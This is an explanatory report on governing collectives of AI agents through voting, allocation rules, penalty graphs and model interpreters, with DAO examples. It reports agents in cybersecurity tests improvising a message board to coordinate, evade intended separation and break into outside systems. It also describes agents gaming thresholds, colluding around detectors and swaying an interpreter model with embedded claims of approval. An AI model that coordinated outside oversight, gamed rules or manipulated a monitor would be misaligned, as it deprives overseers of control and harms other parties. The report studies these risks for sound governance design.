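# Governance mechanisms for collectives of AI agents: from written principle to working specification

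## What a governance mechanism must settle before it can run

A governance mechanism for AI agents is a procedure that turns defined inputs, such as votes, evidence or requests, into decisions or consequences that bind a group of agents. An AI agent here is a program built around a large language model. It plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools, observes the result and plans again. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that answers for it. An agent collective is a group of agents that draw on the same resources or act on each other's work, whether they have one owner or several.

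A collective of agents can form without anyone designing it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, treats agents as one system as soon as one can affect what another does or knows, even if only through a shared file. The marketplaces, insurers and financial firms consulted for the framework in mid-2026 seldom connected agents on purpose, but agents working for different people in the same firm could still interact through documents, calendars and codebases.

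Most controls on AI, such as database permissions, spending limits and lists of requests to refuse, apply to one agent at a time. Every agent in a collective can stay within these controls while the collective does something its owners would never have approved. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an experiment that rewarded language-model agents for picking the same name as their partner. The population settled on shared names, and it could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed that preference alone, so testing the agents one by one would have missed it. The essay also describes a simulated market in which simple pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures of this kind into miscoordination, conflict and collusion,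 all of which require more than one agent.

In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that the company had meant to keep apart during cybersecurity tests improvised a message board, divided up the work and broke into outside systems. Some waited for each other's "hold" and "go" messages, while others refused to take part. METR (2026), an evaluation group that investigated independently, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found one another through the message board. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that the swarm developed its own management rules. Agents can evidently coordinate, and even defer to one another, under rules that no principal has approved.

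Policy organisations have started to list what is missing. In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, published a memo based on a workshop it had held with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which introduces the document, names three needs: shared terminology, better evaluation methods, and clearer mechanisms for oversight and accountability. The memo then proposes action in five areas:

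- standard identifiers and registries for agents
- tests of how agents behave towards other systems
- continuous monitoring with automated containment
- incident reporting
- incentives through liability, insurance and procurement

When the foundation announced a follow-up seminar, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), it was still under discussion which actors should do all this. Each of the five also still needs a written procedure. For automated containment, for instance, the procedure must specify what triggers it, what it shuts down, and who has the authority to switch things back on.

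### Principles, policies and mechanisms

A principle such as "decisions should be fair" states a value, but two people who both accept it can reach opposite decisions in good conscience. A policy commits somebody to a course of action in a class of cases, such as "the operator will divide computing time fairly among customers and answer complaints within a week." That narrows the choice, but a person still has to judge what is fair in each case. A mechanism has to handle ordinary cases without that person's judgment, so any person or program that follows its text should get the same output from the same inputs.

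The requirement becomes very strict in software. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a system for governing language-model agents that compete in a simulated market. Its rules are in a manifest, a machine-readable file outside the agents, and the program that applies them can execute only what the manifest declares. A log links every sanction and notice to an entry in that file. A human official who meets an unforeseen case can ask a colleague or use common sense, but a program like this either stops or runs a default that a programmer wrote without thinking of it as a rule.

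A specification gap is a question that will arise when a mechanism runs but that its text does not answer. Such gaps are common. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed the existing standards and guidance and found plenty of principles, but it found the control layer that manages agents from registration to retirement underspecified. It also described enforcement as disjointed.

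### A pool of 1,000 GPU-hours

Even a simple invented example shows the gaps. Three owners run twelve agents, of which A has six, B has four and C has two. The agents share 1,000 GPU-hours a day. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the kind of chip on which most AI runs. The only rule the owners have agreed on is that "no agent may take more than its fair share."

A governance mechanism must first settle what counts as an agent. The Brookings Institution's *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, a brief on an earlier workshop, reports no consensus on what defines agentic AI. Reid and colleagues count each running instance as an agent, even when many instances come from one specification. Under that definition, owner A can add six agents in a few seconds by starting six more copies. If the pool divides its hours equally among agents, each of the eighteen now gets 55.6 hours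 a day, and A's share rises from 500 hours a day to 667 without A breaking any rule.

"Share" is harder to define. Dividing the hours equally among the original twelve agents gives each agent 83.3 hours, or 500 for A, 333 for B and 167 for C. Dividing them equally among the owners gives each owner 333 hours, which leaves 167 for each of C's agents but only 56 for each of A's. B receives the same amount either way, so it may have little preference between the two. The owners could also divide the hours by what each has paid, or by need. Division by need requires the agents to report their needs, which gives every agent a reason to exaggerate.

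Economists address this problem with mechanism design, which Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, describes as game theory run in reverse: the designer chooses the outcome first, then looks for rules under which self-interested parties with private information will produce it. Under some of these rules, each party does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. But Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when two parties trade and each has private information, no scheme that makes honesty worthwhile can also guarantee all three of an efficient result, a balanced budget and a deal that neither party would rather refuse. "Fair" may likewise combine several requirements that no single rule can meet, and the owners would do better to learn this before they write the software.

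Part of the trouble is that the pool's rule is incomplete. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026) draws on the theory of norms to distinguish constitutive norms, which create institutional facts, from regulative norms, which constrain behaviour. "No agent may take more than its share" is a regulative norm. It cannot be applied until a constitutive norm defines a share, for example "83.3 GPU-hours in one calendar day count as a share".

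Even then, the rule needs a way to measure what each agent takes. The pool's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to processors, could count the hours an agent reserves or the hours it uses. An agent that reserves 100 hours and uses 70 breaks the rule only if reserved hours count. The period matters just as much. An agent that uses 250 hours on Monday and none on Tuesday or Wednesday has taken three times its share under a daily limit, but exactly its share if use is averaged over the three days. And if C's agents are idle all week, it is unclear whether an agent that uses their hours has taken too much or merely prevented waste.

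The rule also needs a consequence for a breach, and it has none. The pool could issue a warning, cut the agent's allowance for the next day or bill its owner. These consequences fall on different parties, which matters if the agent was only following its owner's instructions. Owners also need someone, preferably not the meter's owner, to complain to if they think the meter is wrong.

Finally, the owners will want to change the rule, probably within a week. If every agent has a vote, A holds six of the twelve and can block anything that needs a majority, whereas B and C can outvote A if votes go to owners instead. The owners need a further rule to choose between these voting systems. Ghoroghi borrows a scheme for this from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who distinguished rules for daily action, rules for changing them, and constitutional rules that govern how such changes come about.

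To run the pool, a mechanism needs terms exact enough for a machine to apply, and scholars of institutions already have a grammar for writing them. It also needs a list of members with their voting weights, a procedure for making proposals and counting votes, and a way to put decisions into effect. For enforcement, it needs either a detector, which turns observed behaviour into evidence of a breach, and a scale of penalties, or a guard, which checks each proposed action and allows or blocks it. It needs procedures for complaints, emergencies and amendments. Because all these parts interact, they should be tested together before 1,000 GPU-hours a day depend on them.

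Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, give a shorter list of six: membership, deliberation, voting, a record of dissent, escalation to humans, and an audit trail from which an outsider can reconstruct the decision. They checked five published protocols against it, including the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent-to-Agent, which lets agents delegate tasks to each other. All five lacked voting, a record of dissent and escalation to humans, and the best scored two out of twelve. None of the five is meant to govern a community, so the low scores mainly show how much remains to be built on top of them.

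Kang and Diponegoro's list looks too short, though. They treat norm enforcement as part of deliberation and voting, and resource allocation as an outcome of governance rather than part of the mechanism. In the GPU pool, that would leave nobody monitoring usage between votes.

### Preventing a breach or punishing it

Research on multi-agent systems has long distinguished between guards and penalties, under the names regimentation and enforcement. Regimentation makes a forbidden action impossible, while enforcement leaves it possible, detects it and attaches a consequence. In the pool, a scheduler using regimentation would refuse any job that would take an agent past 83.3 hours. Under enforcement, the job would run, the detector would report it and the agent's allowance would shrink the next day.

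Regimentation has drawbacks. According to *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, someone must be able to build the hard constraint, and the constraint leaves no room for exceptions, such as a driver who speeds in an emergency. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) adds that regimentation reduces the agents' autonomy, whereas a sanction only discourages violations. Blocking an action also does not guarantee the state of affairs the rule was meant to protect. In Ghoroghi's example, a guard can stop a heating command that would overheat a room, but the room may still overheat for reasons the guard's model left out. The pool has the same weakness, because a scheduler can hold every agent to 83.3 hours and still give A two thirds of the pool if it does not detect the copies.

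Sanctions work only to the extent that agents value what the institution controls, as Ghoroghi notes. In a simulated society of AI agents, *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) found that a single agent, called Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Most sanctioned agents offended again, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's profile instructed it to create conflict, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent with an ordinary task would react, but it does show that an agent can receive a penalty as text and keep following its instructions. According to the paper, courts, contracts and liability can still reach the organisations that run the agents, which is one reason for a mechanism to record which organisation runs each agent.

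### How a DAO takes a decision

People have been running governance rules as code, with real money at stake, for about ten years, mostly on blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in common so that no single party can quietly alter it. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written when somebody calls it. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its funds and rules in smart contracts, and its members vote on changes to them. Uniswap, a currency exchange, and MakerDAO, which maintains a digital currency, are well-known examples. Together, DAOs are the largest body of governance rules that anyone has run as code.

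Much of that code follows a common pattern. *How to set up on-chain governance*, OpenZeppelin's guide to its widely used library of ready-made contracts, illustrates it with a DAO that wants to pay a team a grant. The DAO has a treasury, the funds its contracts control. It also has a governance token, a tradable unit that carries voting rights, so a member with twice the tokens has twice the votes. Holders may delegate their voting power to someone else, but those who want to vote themselves must first name themselves as delegate.

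A member starts the process by submitting a proposal, which contains a description for human readers and a list of actions to execute. Each action specifies which contract to call, what instruction to give it, and how much currency to send. Here the only action is to transfer a stated number of tokens to the team's address. If the proposal passes, the DAO's contract performs only the listed actions, even if they differ from the description. A DAO can restrict proposals to members with enough voting power, though OpenZeppelin's example sets that threshold at zero.

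In the example, one day passes before voting begins. The contract then takes a snapshot, which fixes each account's voting power as of that moment. Without a snapshot, a holder could vote, move the tokens to a second account and vote again. Delegates then have a week to vote for or against the proposal or to abstain. To succeed, a proposal needs more votes for than against and must meet a quorum, the minimum voting power that must take part for the result to count. The guide sets the quorum at 4 per cent of all tokens, which it describes as the usual figure. Votes for the proposal and abstentions count towards the quorum.

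A successful proposal goes into a timelock, which enforces a delay between the decision and its execution. Members who dislike the outcome can withdraw their money during the delay. After that, anyone can execute the proposal and transfer the grant, if the DAO has set its permissions that way. The timelock contract should hold the treasury's funds because it executes the proposals.

Every number in this sequence is a choice, and other DAOs choose differently. Compound, a lending service whose contracts served as a model for many others, requires 25,000 of its tokens to make a proposal. It allows two days for review, then records voting weights and allows three days for the vote. A proposal passes with a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour.

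Compound's last condition counts only votes in favour towards the 400,000, whereas the OpenZeppelin settings also count abstentions towards the quorum. In a hypothetical DAO with ten million tokens, OpenZeppelin's 4 per cent quorum would also be 400,000. If 250,000 votes were cast for a proposal and 200,000 against, with 160,000 abstaining, the proposal would pass under the OpenZeppelin settings because votes for and abstentions add up to 410,000. It would fail under Compound's condition because only 250,000 votes were in favour. A programmer asked to build "a majority with a quorum of 400,000" could not know which rule was meant, because the phrase describes both.

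### How far the comparison holds

A DAO resembles the GPU pool in that parties who may not trust one another share something valuable, and software turns their inputs into results without an official in the middle. The pool is an example of what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, in which several organisations accept a common framework and none can control the whole alone. Under singular governance, where one organisation owns every agent, the owner can fill a specification gap by decree. In open environments there may be nobody to fill it. The steps a DAO proposal goes through are therefore a reasonable first draft of how the pool might change its rule.

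A voting specification written for token holders is only a draft for a collective of agents. Token holders gain no votes by splitting their tokens among a thousand accounts, but if each agent gets one vote, splitting one agent's task among a thousand agents adds 999 votes.

Speed is another difference. Under OpenZeppelin's example settings, voting ends at least eight days after a proposal is made, and the timelock starts only after that. In those eight days the pool hands out 8,000 GPU-hours under the rule the proposal would change. Reid and colleagues warn that failures among agents can spread faster than a human can intervene. Shortening the vote to a few minutes would suit the agents but leave their principals too little time to take part.

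The third difference is how much information a vote carries. In *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), Christian List, a philosopher who studies group agency, describes a study of multiple-choice exams in which the most common answer in a class did much better, on average, than the individual students. Pooling works this well when the voters' errors are largely independent. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same errors, and Reid and colleagues expect a single flaw to repeat identically across every instance. Twelve votes from copies of one model may therefore carry little more information than one vote, even if they exceed the quorum.

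Penalties are also hard to apply to AI agents. A token holder has a stake to lose, and a company has assets. List asked what one would take from an AI system but left the question open. Reid and colleagues observe that agents' identities are too transient for dismissal or liability to deter them.

DAOs also have an advantage in record-keeping. When a DAO pays a grant, the payment and the record of it are the same event, so no one has to check whether it happened. Most of what agents do happens outside any such ledger. The scheduler can report that A's agents used 500 GPU-hours yesterday, but a person or a program has to find out whether those were six agents with six jobs or one job under six names.

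## Turning a written rule into one a machine can apply

The scheduler that runs the GPU pool can compare numbers, names and times, so it can apply "fair share" only after somebody replaces the phrase with ones that appear in its records. In the 1990s, political scientists developed a method for breaking such rules into parts to study human institutions, and engineers have since adopted it.

### The slots of a rule

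*A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) sorts the statements that guide behaviour in a group into rules, norms and shared strategies. Its grammar has five slots: whom the statement addresses (attribute), whether they must, may or must not act (deontic), the act itself (aim), the circumstances in which it applies (condition), and the consequence of a breach ("or else").

*People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements* (Watkins and Westphal, 2015) repeats three of Ostrom's examples. Villagers must not let their animals trample the irrigation channels, or else the owner pays a fine. This statement fills all five slots, so it is a rule. Anyone who uses the shared microwave must clean up their own mess, but there is no penalty if they don't, so this is a norm. When a phone call drops, the person who placed it calls back. This has neither a "must" nor a penalty, so it is a shared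 strategy.

In *Dissecting Policy Designs*, Siddiki, Weible and colleagues (2011) added a sixth slot for the object, which is whatever the act affects, and applied the extended grammar to four policies that govern fish farming in Colorado. The table below shows the pool's sentence with all six slots. Its right-hand column holds the invented owners' decisions.

| Slot | "No agent may take more than its fair share" | What the owners write |
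|---|---|---|
| Attribute | "agent" | each of the twelve agents on the register, together with every copy it starts |
| Deontic | "no … may" | must not |
| Aim | "take" | reserve |
| Object | "more than its fair share" | more than one share of GPU-hours |
| Condition | nothing | in one calendar day, by the scheduler's clock |
| Or else | nothing | the scheduler must move the agent to the next penalty state |

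By Crawford and Ostrom's test, the original sentence was never a rule. It had no "or else", which made it a norm.

Two of the decisions close gaps in the sentence. If owner A starts six more copies, each now draws on the allowance of the agent that started it, so A gains nothing as long as the scheduler can recognise a copy. The owners chose "reserve" over "use" because nobody else can run a job on reserved hours, even if they sit idle.

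The condition slot is easy to overlook because an empty one still has a meaning. *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020) divides the slot into an activation condition, which fixes when the statement applies, and an execution constraint, which qualifies how the act may happen. If the text gives neither, the defaults are "under all conditions" and "no constraints". The pool's rule therefore applies under all conditions, so an agent that reserves one of C's idle hours on top of its own share breaks it. The owners could avoid this with an activation condition such as "when another agent has a job waiting", but they leave it out of their first version and accept that some hours will go to waste.

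The word "share" in the object slot still needs a definition. The revised grammar has a separate set of slots for constitutive statements such as definitions. The main ones hold the thing defined, the verb that defines it and its defining properties. Here the definition can be "a share is one twelfth of the GPU-hours the pool offers that day", which gives each agent 83.3 hours on a normal day and 75 if a tenth of the processors fail. If a share were instead fixed at 83.3 GPU-hours, the twelve agents would be entitled to 999.6 hours between them on a day when the pool had only 900, and the text would not determine who goes short.

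A definition can also have an "or else". Frantz and Siddiki call such consequences existential because they can invalidate the thing defined instead of punishing anyone. The pool needs one in case the scheduler fails to publish the day's capacity before midnight. If that happens, the new share has no effect and yesterday's share stays in force.

For ordinary rules, Frantz and Siddiki treat "or else" as a link to a second statement, which has its own actor and deontic. In their organic farming example, farmers must comply with the regulations, or else the certifier must suspend or revoke their certification, or else the US Department of Agriculture may revoke the certifier's accreditation. The chain ends with that "may", and no further statement penalises the department if it does nothing. The last statement in any finite chain of this kind depends on somebody's willingness to act. In the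 pool, the scheduler must penalise the agent, or else the owners may replace whoever operates the scheduler. With this written down, the owners can at least see where enforcement depends on them.

Watkins and Westphal report that Ostrom set three further conditions for a consequence to count as an "or else". It must result from a collective decision, another rule or norm must back it, and someone must have a duty to monitor. So a penalty that A's engineers quietly added to the scheduler would not turn the norm into a rule, even if it ran reliably.

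Software such as *IG Parser* (2025) can help encode statements in the grammar, which covers spoken and informal rules as well as legal texts. Deciding what goes into each slot is harder. Watkins and Westphal studied groups restoring oak woodland around Chicago, using 80 interviews and notes from meetings and workdays. They first tried to mark up the statements in standard text-analysis software, but this failed because people described how things get done in anecdotes scattered across an interview. So they extracted the statements by hand. The two researchers agreed 80 per cent of the time on an initial subset and settled the rest by discussion. That is good agreement for this kind of research, and interviews are messier than a written policy, but the remaining disagreement still suggests that more than one person should do the translation and that they should compare results before anyone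 writes code.

The same study found that norms were common and strongly influenced what people did. Such norms are seldom written into the rules. The pool's owners may all assume that nobody will book every processor at once, but a scheduler that has only the written rules will not enforce that limit.

### Electronic institutions

Engineers wanted to hold programs to rules without knowing how the programs worked inside. A group at an artificial intelligence institute near Barcelona has worked on this since around the turn of the century. Arcos, Esteva and colleagues (2005) describe systems whose participants are unknown in advance, come from different developers, represent different parties and act to maximise their own utility. Human societies handle such situations with institutions, so the group proposed to build electronic ones. *On the Formal Specification of Electronic Institutions*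 (Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2001) is an early formal treatment of the idea.

An electronic institution consists of roles, scenes, admissible messages, and transitions between stages or scenes. A scene is a structured conversation with a fixed purpose. In the pool, a "booking" scene would have two roles, requester and scheduler. In its opening state, the only admissible message is a request from a requester for a number of hours on a particular day. The scene then moves to a pending state, in which the scheduler may grant or refuse the request and the requester may withdraw it. Any other message is invalid, including a grant that a requester sends to itself.

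Two programs turn such a design into a running system. ISLANDER, a graphical editor, produces a specification file, and AMELI reads the file and runs the institution. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, stress that the program can interpret any institution specification, so a new set of rules doesn't need a new enforcement program. At run time, AMELI gives each agent a governor, a component that sits between that agent and the others. The governor keeps a copy of the institution's current state and passes on only the messages that are valid in that state. Only these messages count as actions and can change the state. This is the regimentation described in the previous section, applied to speech. Designers can also use the tools to analyse a specification before running it and to refine it in stages, according to Esteva, de la Cruz and colleagues (2004), in *Engineering Open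 Multi-Agent Systems as Electronic Institutions*.

Much of this carries over to language-model agents, with two difficulties. The first is that these agents write free text, and "could I have whatever B isn't using tonight?" is not a valid message in the booking scene. Either the agents must fill in a form, which today's models do well, or something must translate their prose into the form, which makes the translator part of the institution. The second is that a governor controls only what passes through it. The OpenAI agents that improvised a message board in July 2026 would have been outside its control as soon as they did so.

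### The manifest

Two companion papers from January 2026, which share the main title *Institutional AI*, also separate a specification file from the general program that runs it. The framework paper sets out the theory, and the market paper describes the working system. Both build on Ostrom's grammar and on electronic institutions. Their specification file, called the manifest, centres on a governance graph, which is a published list of the states an agent can be in and the permitted moves between them.

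The framework paper defines the graph as G = (Q, E, δ). Q is the set of states, E is the set of moves (the graph's edges), and δ is a function from Q × Σ to Q, where Σ is the set of signals the detector can send. Given an agent's current state and a signal, δ returns the next state.

The notation is useful because a function needs a value for every combination of state and signal. If the pool has three states, "active", "warned" and "reduced" (a smaller allowance), and two signals, "breach" and "clean week", there are six combinations. A breach moves an active agent to warned and a warned agent to reduced. A clean week returns a warned or reduced agent to active and leaves an active one unchanged. The sixth combination is a breach by an agent that is already reduced. A designer who draws the graph as a ladder can easily forget this case, and the worst offender could then break the rule without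 further consequence. The market system covers the equivalent case with a loop, so a firm that offends again while "fined" stays in that state and pays a higher rate.

Suppose that on Tuesday one of B's agents, B3, reserves 95 hours. The detector opens a case that cites the rule by a fixed identifier, such as "share_limit". The policy program, the part of the manifest that maps evidence to moves, takes the case and B3's current state and requests a move by its key, "share_limit:active->warned". Each key still names the same move if somebody later adds a state or reorders the file.

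A controller then checks that the move is in the manifest, that B3 is in the "active" state and that no cooldown, a minimum interval between moves, is still running. If all three hold, it makes the move. A table of parameters supplies the details. In the market system, the table sets fines at 35, 75 and 100 per cent of a round's profits, with a floor of $200, and lets a firm earn a credit towards relief after two rounds of improved conduct. Separate timing rules set when a penalty starts and expires. Other rules set how the system numbers and orders its cases, which matters if a breach and the end of a clean week arrive together, and how it words the notices agents receive.

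Finally, the controller writes an entry in a log that it can add to but can't delete from. The entry records the case, the key, the old and new states, and the time the change takes effect. The controller also logs the moves it blocked.

Each entry also carries two cryptographic fingerprints of the manifest, one of the file's exact bytes and one of its content in a standardised form. The system computes them with SHA-256, a standard procedure that reduces a file of any length to a 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same number. Changing the spacing alters only the first fingerprint, while raising the pool's limit from 83.3 hours to 90 alters both. When B disputes Tuesday's warning, it can therefore establish which rules were in force that day, although it can't tell from the fingerprints whether the person who last changed the rules had the right to.

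In this design, the "or else" clause specifies a move the controller is permitted to make. The market paper gives the full encoding of one rule. A firm (attribute) is obligated (deontic) to choose independently (aim) its production quantities (object). The condition is that the detector finds evidence of collusion in public market data, and the "or else" is the move from "active" to "warning". The controller can make only declared moves, so it cannot improvise a harsher penalty or respond to an offence that nobody foresaw.

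The framework paper uses the grammar to explain why it proposes penalties. An instruction in an agent's prompt, or a disposition instilled in training, has a deontic but no "or else", so it is a norm. People often follow norms out of guilt or concern for their reputation, but AI agents may have no reliable equivalent. In the market experiment, a written ban on collusion made no reliable difference, whereas the manifest and its penalties reduced collusion substantially.

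### The smallest graph that will do

Both papers argue for keeping the graph as small as the job allows. Every extra state, move and parameter adds running costs, makes the institution harder for agents and auditors to understand, and gives agents another thing to exploit. In experiments, a small graph also makes it easier to trace a change in behaviour to a change in the manifest.

The framework paper estimates that a graph with two states, "active" and "suspended", needs about three parameters: a detection threshold, a length of suspension and a list of what a suspended agent may not do. Adding a warning state raises the total to about nine, and then adding fines and several ways back to good standing raises it above eighteen. The two-state version is easy to understand, but it treats trivial and blatant breaches the same way. This may lead cautious agents to avoid legitimate behaviour,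 and bold ones to accept occasional suspensions and keep breaking the rule.

The market paper calls five elements necessary for its market: a normal state, a warning, a penalty that costs money, removal as a last resort, and a way back. It does not show that all five are necessary, because the experiment compared one graph with no governance and with the written ban, but never with a smaller graph. Three states might have worked just as well. The framework paper acknowledges that no single layout is right everywhere and that more structure helps when it captures distinctions that matter. It also suggests that a shared resource may need states that track cumulative use instead of separate violations, which could well apply to the pool. "Smallest sufficient" is sensible advice for choosing between two graphs that both work, but only testing can show which graphs work.

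The framework paper also makes the bolder claim that a graph is much easier to verify than a population of agents. Checking every pair of agents for harmful interactions takes N(N − 1)/2 checks for N agents, or 66 for the pool's twelve and 153 if A adds six more. The graph needs to be verified only once, however many agents there are. After that, someone has to track each agent's state, and that work grows in proportion to N.

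The owners would have to redo at least one part of the check whenever the pool's membership changed much. That part verifies that the penalty exceeds what an agent gains from a breach, and the gain depends on who else is in the pool. An agent that overbooks alone gains a few hours, but six agents that overbook together might delay a competitor's product by a week.

### Thresholds and interpreters

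This machinery leaves words like "fair" and "independently" undefined, but the manifest needs a condition that is either met or not met. The designer can either replace the word with a measurement and a threshold, or keep the word and have a model interpret it.

The market paper takes the first approach. Its detector computes statistics from the quantities that firms produce and compares them with fixed thresholds, without calling a language model. Firms cannot argue with the detector, and because the same data always produce the same finding, an owner who doubts a finding can run the calculation again.

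The detector's signals, though, are only loosely related to independence. One fires when a minimum number of firms change their output by a minimum percentage, in the same direction, between one round and the next. Two colluding firms could avoid it by making their changes one round apart. The other three signals look for unusually similar output over several rounds, for concentration, and for firms that specialise in different products, and these would catch some of the evasion. The detector would also flag two firms run by copies of one model if they saw the same prices and made the same cut, even if neither took any account of the other. The paper acknowledges that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. Its own thresholds were set to keep false alarms rare, even though some early breaches would go unnoticed as a result.

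The pool's threshold is just as easy to game. A thousand GPU-hours a day is about 42 GPUs running around the clock, so one agent's daily share is enough to book the whole pool for two hours. An agent can book every GPU from 10 p.m. to midnight, then use the next day's share to keep them until 2 a.m. It shuts everyone else out for four hours and stays within the limit on both days.

The owners could cap each agent at ten processors at a time. But A's six agents could then take seven each and hold the entire pool from eight in the morning until eight at night, using the 500 hours they are entitled to. The next patch would be a cap per owner, probably followed by another. Each patch adds a parameter to a graph that was meant to be small.

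Experiences like this have led Nathan Schneider, a long-standing advocate of deterministic rules, to reconsider. Schneider, who wrote the book *Governable Spaces*, wants online communities to govern themselves instead of being governed by whoever administers the server. He and his collaborators had argued for "modular politics", in which a software platform holds the administrator's powers and a community plugs in the procedures it wants, such as a referendum that can remove the administrator of a group chat. A procedure could involve human discretion, but they argued that the platform underneath had to be deterministic, with the same inputs always producing the same outputs, because otherwise power would drift back to the people with the technical skills.

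Schneider (2026), in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, now reluctantly doubts this. Modular politics proved hard to build, as he learned from his own attempt, and it did not catch on. DAOs that used one such platform, Aragon, suffered from gaming and hacking. When rules are clear, he observes, someone finds a way to violate their spirit for private advantage. Ordinary members also can't follow a deterministic system once it becomes at all complex, so power returns to the experts.

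Two developments gave him the idea for an alternative. Anthropic guides its model Claude with a readable essay of nearly 30,000 words instead of a long list of commands. Users of OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent operate their computer, have shown that agents can manage technical systems from plain-language instructions, though the agents have also caused many problems. So he proposes a "constitutional agent", a bot with administrator powers that follows a constitution its community has written in ordinary language. The constitution could state the community's values and also set exact rules, such as the vote needed to amend it. A supermajority of members could override the bot.

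Schneider reports no trial of such an agent, and he had human communities in mind, many of which have no programmer. His best argument, that people should be able to write and read their own rules, is weaker for three companies with engineers on staff. But his point about the spirit of a rule matters more here, because the pool's agents can probably find loopholes faster than their owners can close them. A model given the rule "no agent may take more than its fair share" and the overnight bookings might well detect the problem without anyone patching the rule.

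The model might also find a breach on one reading and miss it on the next. Schneider accepts that an AI agent's outputs vary even when the prompt is identical. Suppose a model finds a breach in the overnight bookings in 80 per cent of its readings. With a single reading, one agent in five escapes by chance. Taking the majority of three readings raises the chance of a finding to about 90 per cent, and five readings raise it to 94. Repetition makes the ruling more predictable but not necessarily more accurate, because a model that misreads the case 80 per cent of the time will also be wrong more consistently.

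Repetition doesn't help against persuasion either, because text that sways one reading is likely to sway the others. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) describes "prompt infection", in which one model accepts an instruction embedded in another's output. An agent in the pool could try to sway the interpreter by labelling its job "priority run, approved by all three owners". The paper also describes how the meaning of a key term can shift as models paraphrase each other, and warns that supervising models can share the biases of the models they watch. If the interpreter and A's six agents all run on one model, A's reasons may be unusually likely to persuade it. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often such failures would occur.

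Schneider observes that working systems mix the two kinds of mechanism, which suggests a reasonable division. Anything the scheduler can count should be governed by a threshold, because owners can predict and check the result. A model, being less reliable, should be used only where gaming a threshold does more harm than an occasional bad ruling, and where a bad ruling is easy to reverse. In the pool, the scheduler would enforce the daily limit, and a model would judge only whether an agent, alone or with others of the same owner, timed its bookings to shut out other owners.

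### What a specification must add if a model interprets it

The rule "A language model decides whether the bookings were fair" is itself underspecified. The text has to name the model and its exact version, since a newer version may interpret the same sentence differently. It should also include the full prompt, the settings that control randomness, how many times the model is run, and what happens when the results differ. The market system's manifest already records the name and version of the program that interprets it, so these entries could go there. Because models go out of service, the owners also need to decide in advance who picks the successor. They would be wise to run the successor on old cases first to see which rulings change.

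Evidence needs similar care. For the pool, the interpreter could receive the booking times, the queue of waiting jobs and the register that links agents to owners, all of which come from the scheduler. Job titles and explanations come from the agents, which have an interest in the outcome. The simplest protection is to leave both out, but then an agent with a good reason for booking the whole night can't give it. If the owners do let agents explain themselves, the explanation should go in a separate field marked as a party's claim, and the prompt should tell the model to treat it as one. This lowers the risk of manipulation but doesn't remove it.

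The specification should also limit what a ruling can do. The pool's interpreter model may return "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". Only "yes" changes the agent's status, from "active" to "warned", and this takes no hours away from the agent. The model never chooses a penalty and cannot move an agent to "reduced". The controller applies the model's answer as it would a finding from the scheduler.

Rulings also need review, and a log alone is not enough for that. An auditor can rerun a threshold and get the same result, but a second run of the model may give a different result even if the first was right. The log should include all of the model's input, each of its readings and its stated reasons, so that a person can judge the case afresh. Bisconti and colleagues recommend a diversity of oversight signals and a separation of authority among supervisors. In the pool, that would mean at least a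 second model from a different developer and a reviewer who doesn't work for the owner under suspicion. The rule has to state how long an owner has to ask for a review and whether the warning stands in the meantime. Someone should also review a random sample of the "no" answers, because an agent that has persuaded the model not to issue a warning won't appeal.

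## Who may vote and what a majority costs

A vote can change the rule that the pool's owners wrote for the scheduler, so whoever can assemble a majority can redefine a share, drop the penalties or give one owner all the hours. The owners therefore need to settle who may vote, and with what weight, before they vote on anything else.

Blockchain organisations had to decide who may vote without knowing who anyone was. Anyone can open an address, the blockchain equivalent of an account, without paying or giving a name, and one person can open thousands. If each address had a vote, one person could outvote everybody else by opening enough of them. Posing as many members to gain influence is called a Sybil attack. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, explains that DAOs avoid the problem by giving votes to tokens instead of addresses. But the tokens trade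 freely, so anyone with enough money can buy a majority.

### When a takeover pays

An attacker who buys votes can sell them again afterwards. A takeover therefore pays when

C − R < V

where C is the price of enough votes to win, R is what those votes resell for, and V is the value that the vote can reach. A cautious attacker would also deduct fees and multiply V by the chance of success. V covers everything a passed proposal can move, which may be more than the DAO's own treasury. It can also be less than it seems, because an attack tends to depress the price of the DAO's token, and many treasuries consist largely of that token.

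Turnout and quorum determine C. Under a rule like Compound's, the votes in favour must exceed both the votes against and a fixed quorum, so the attacker has to buy slightly more than the larger of the two. Across the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, an average of only 5 per cent of all tokens were used in recent votes. When hardly anyone votes against a proposal, the number of tokens the attacker has to buy depends only on the quorum.

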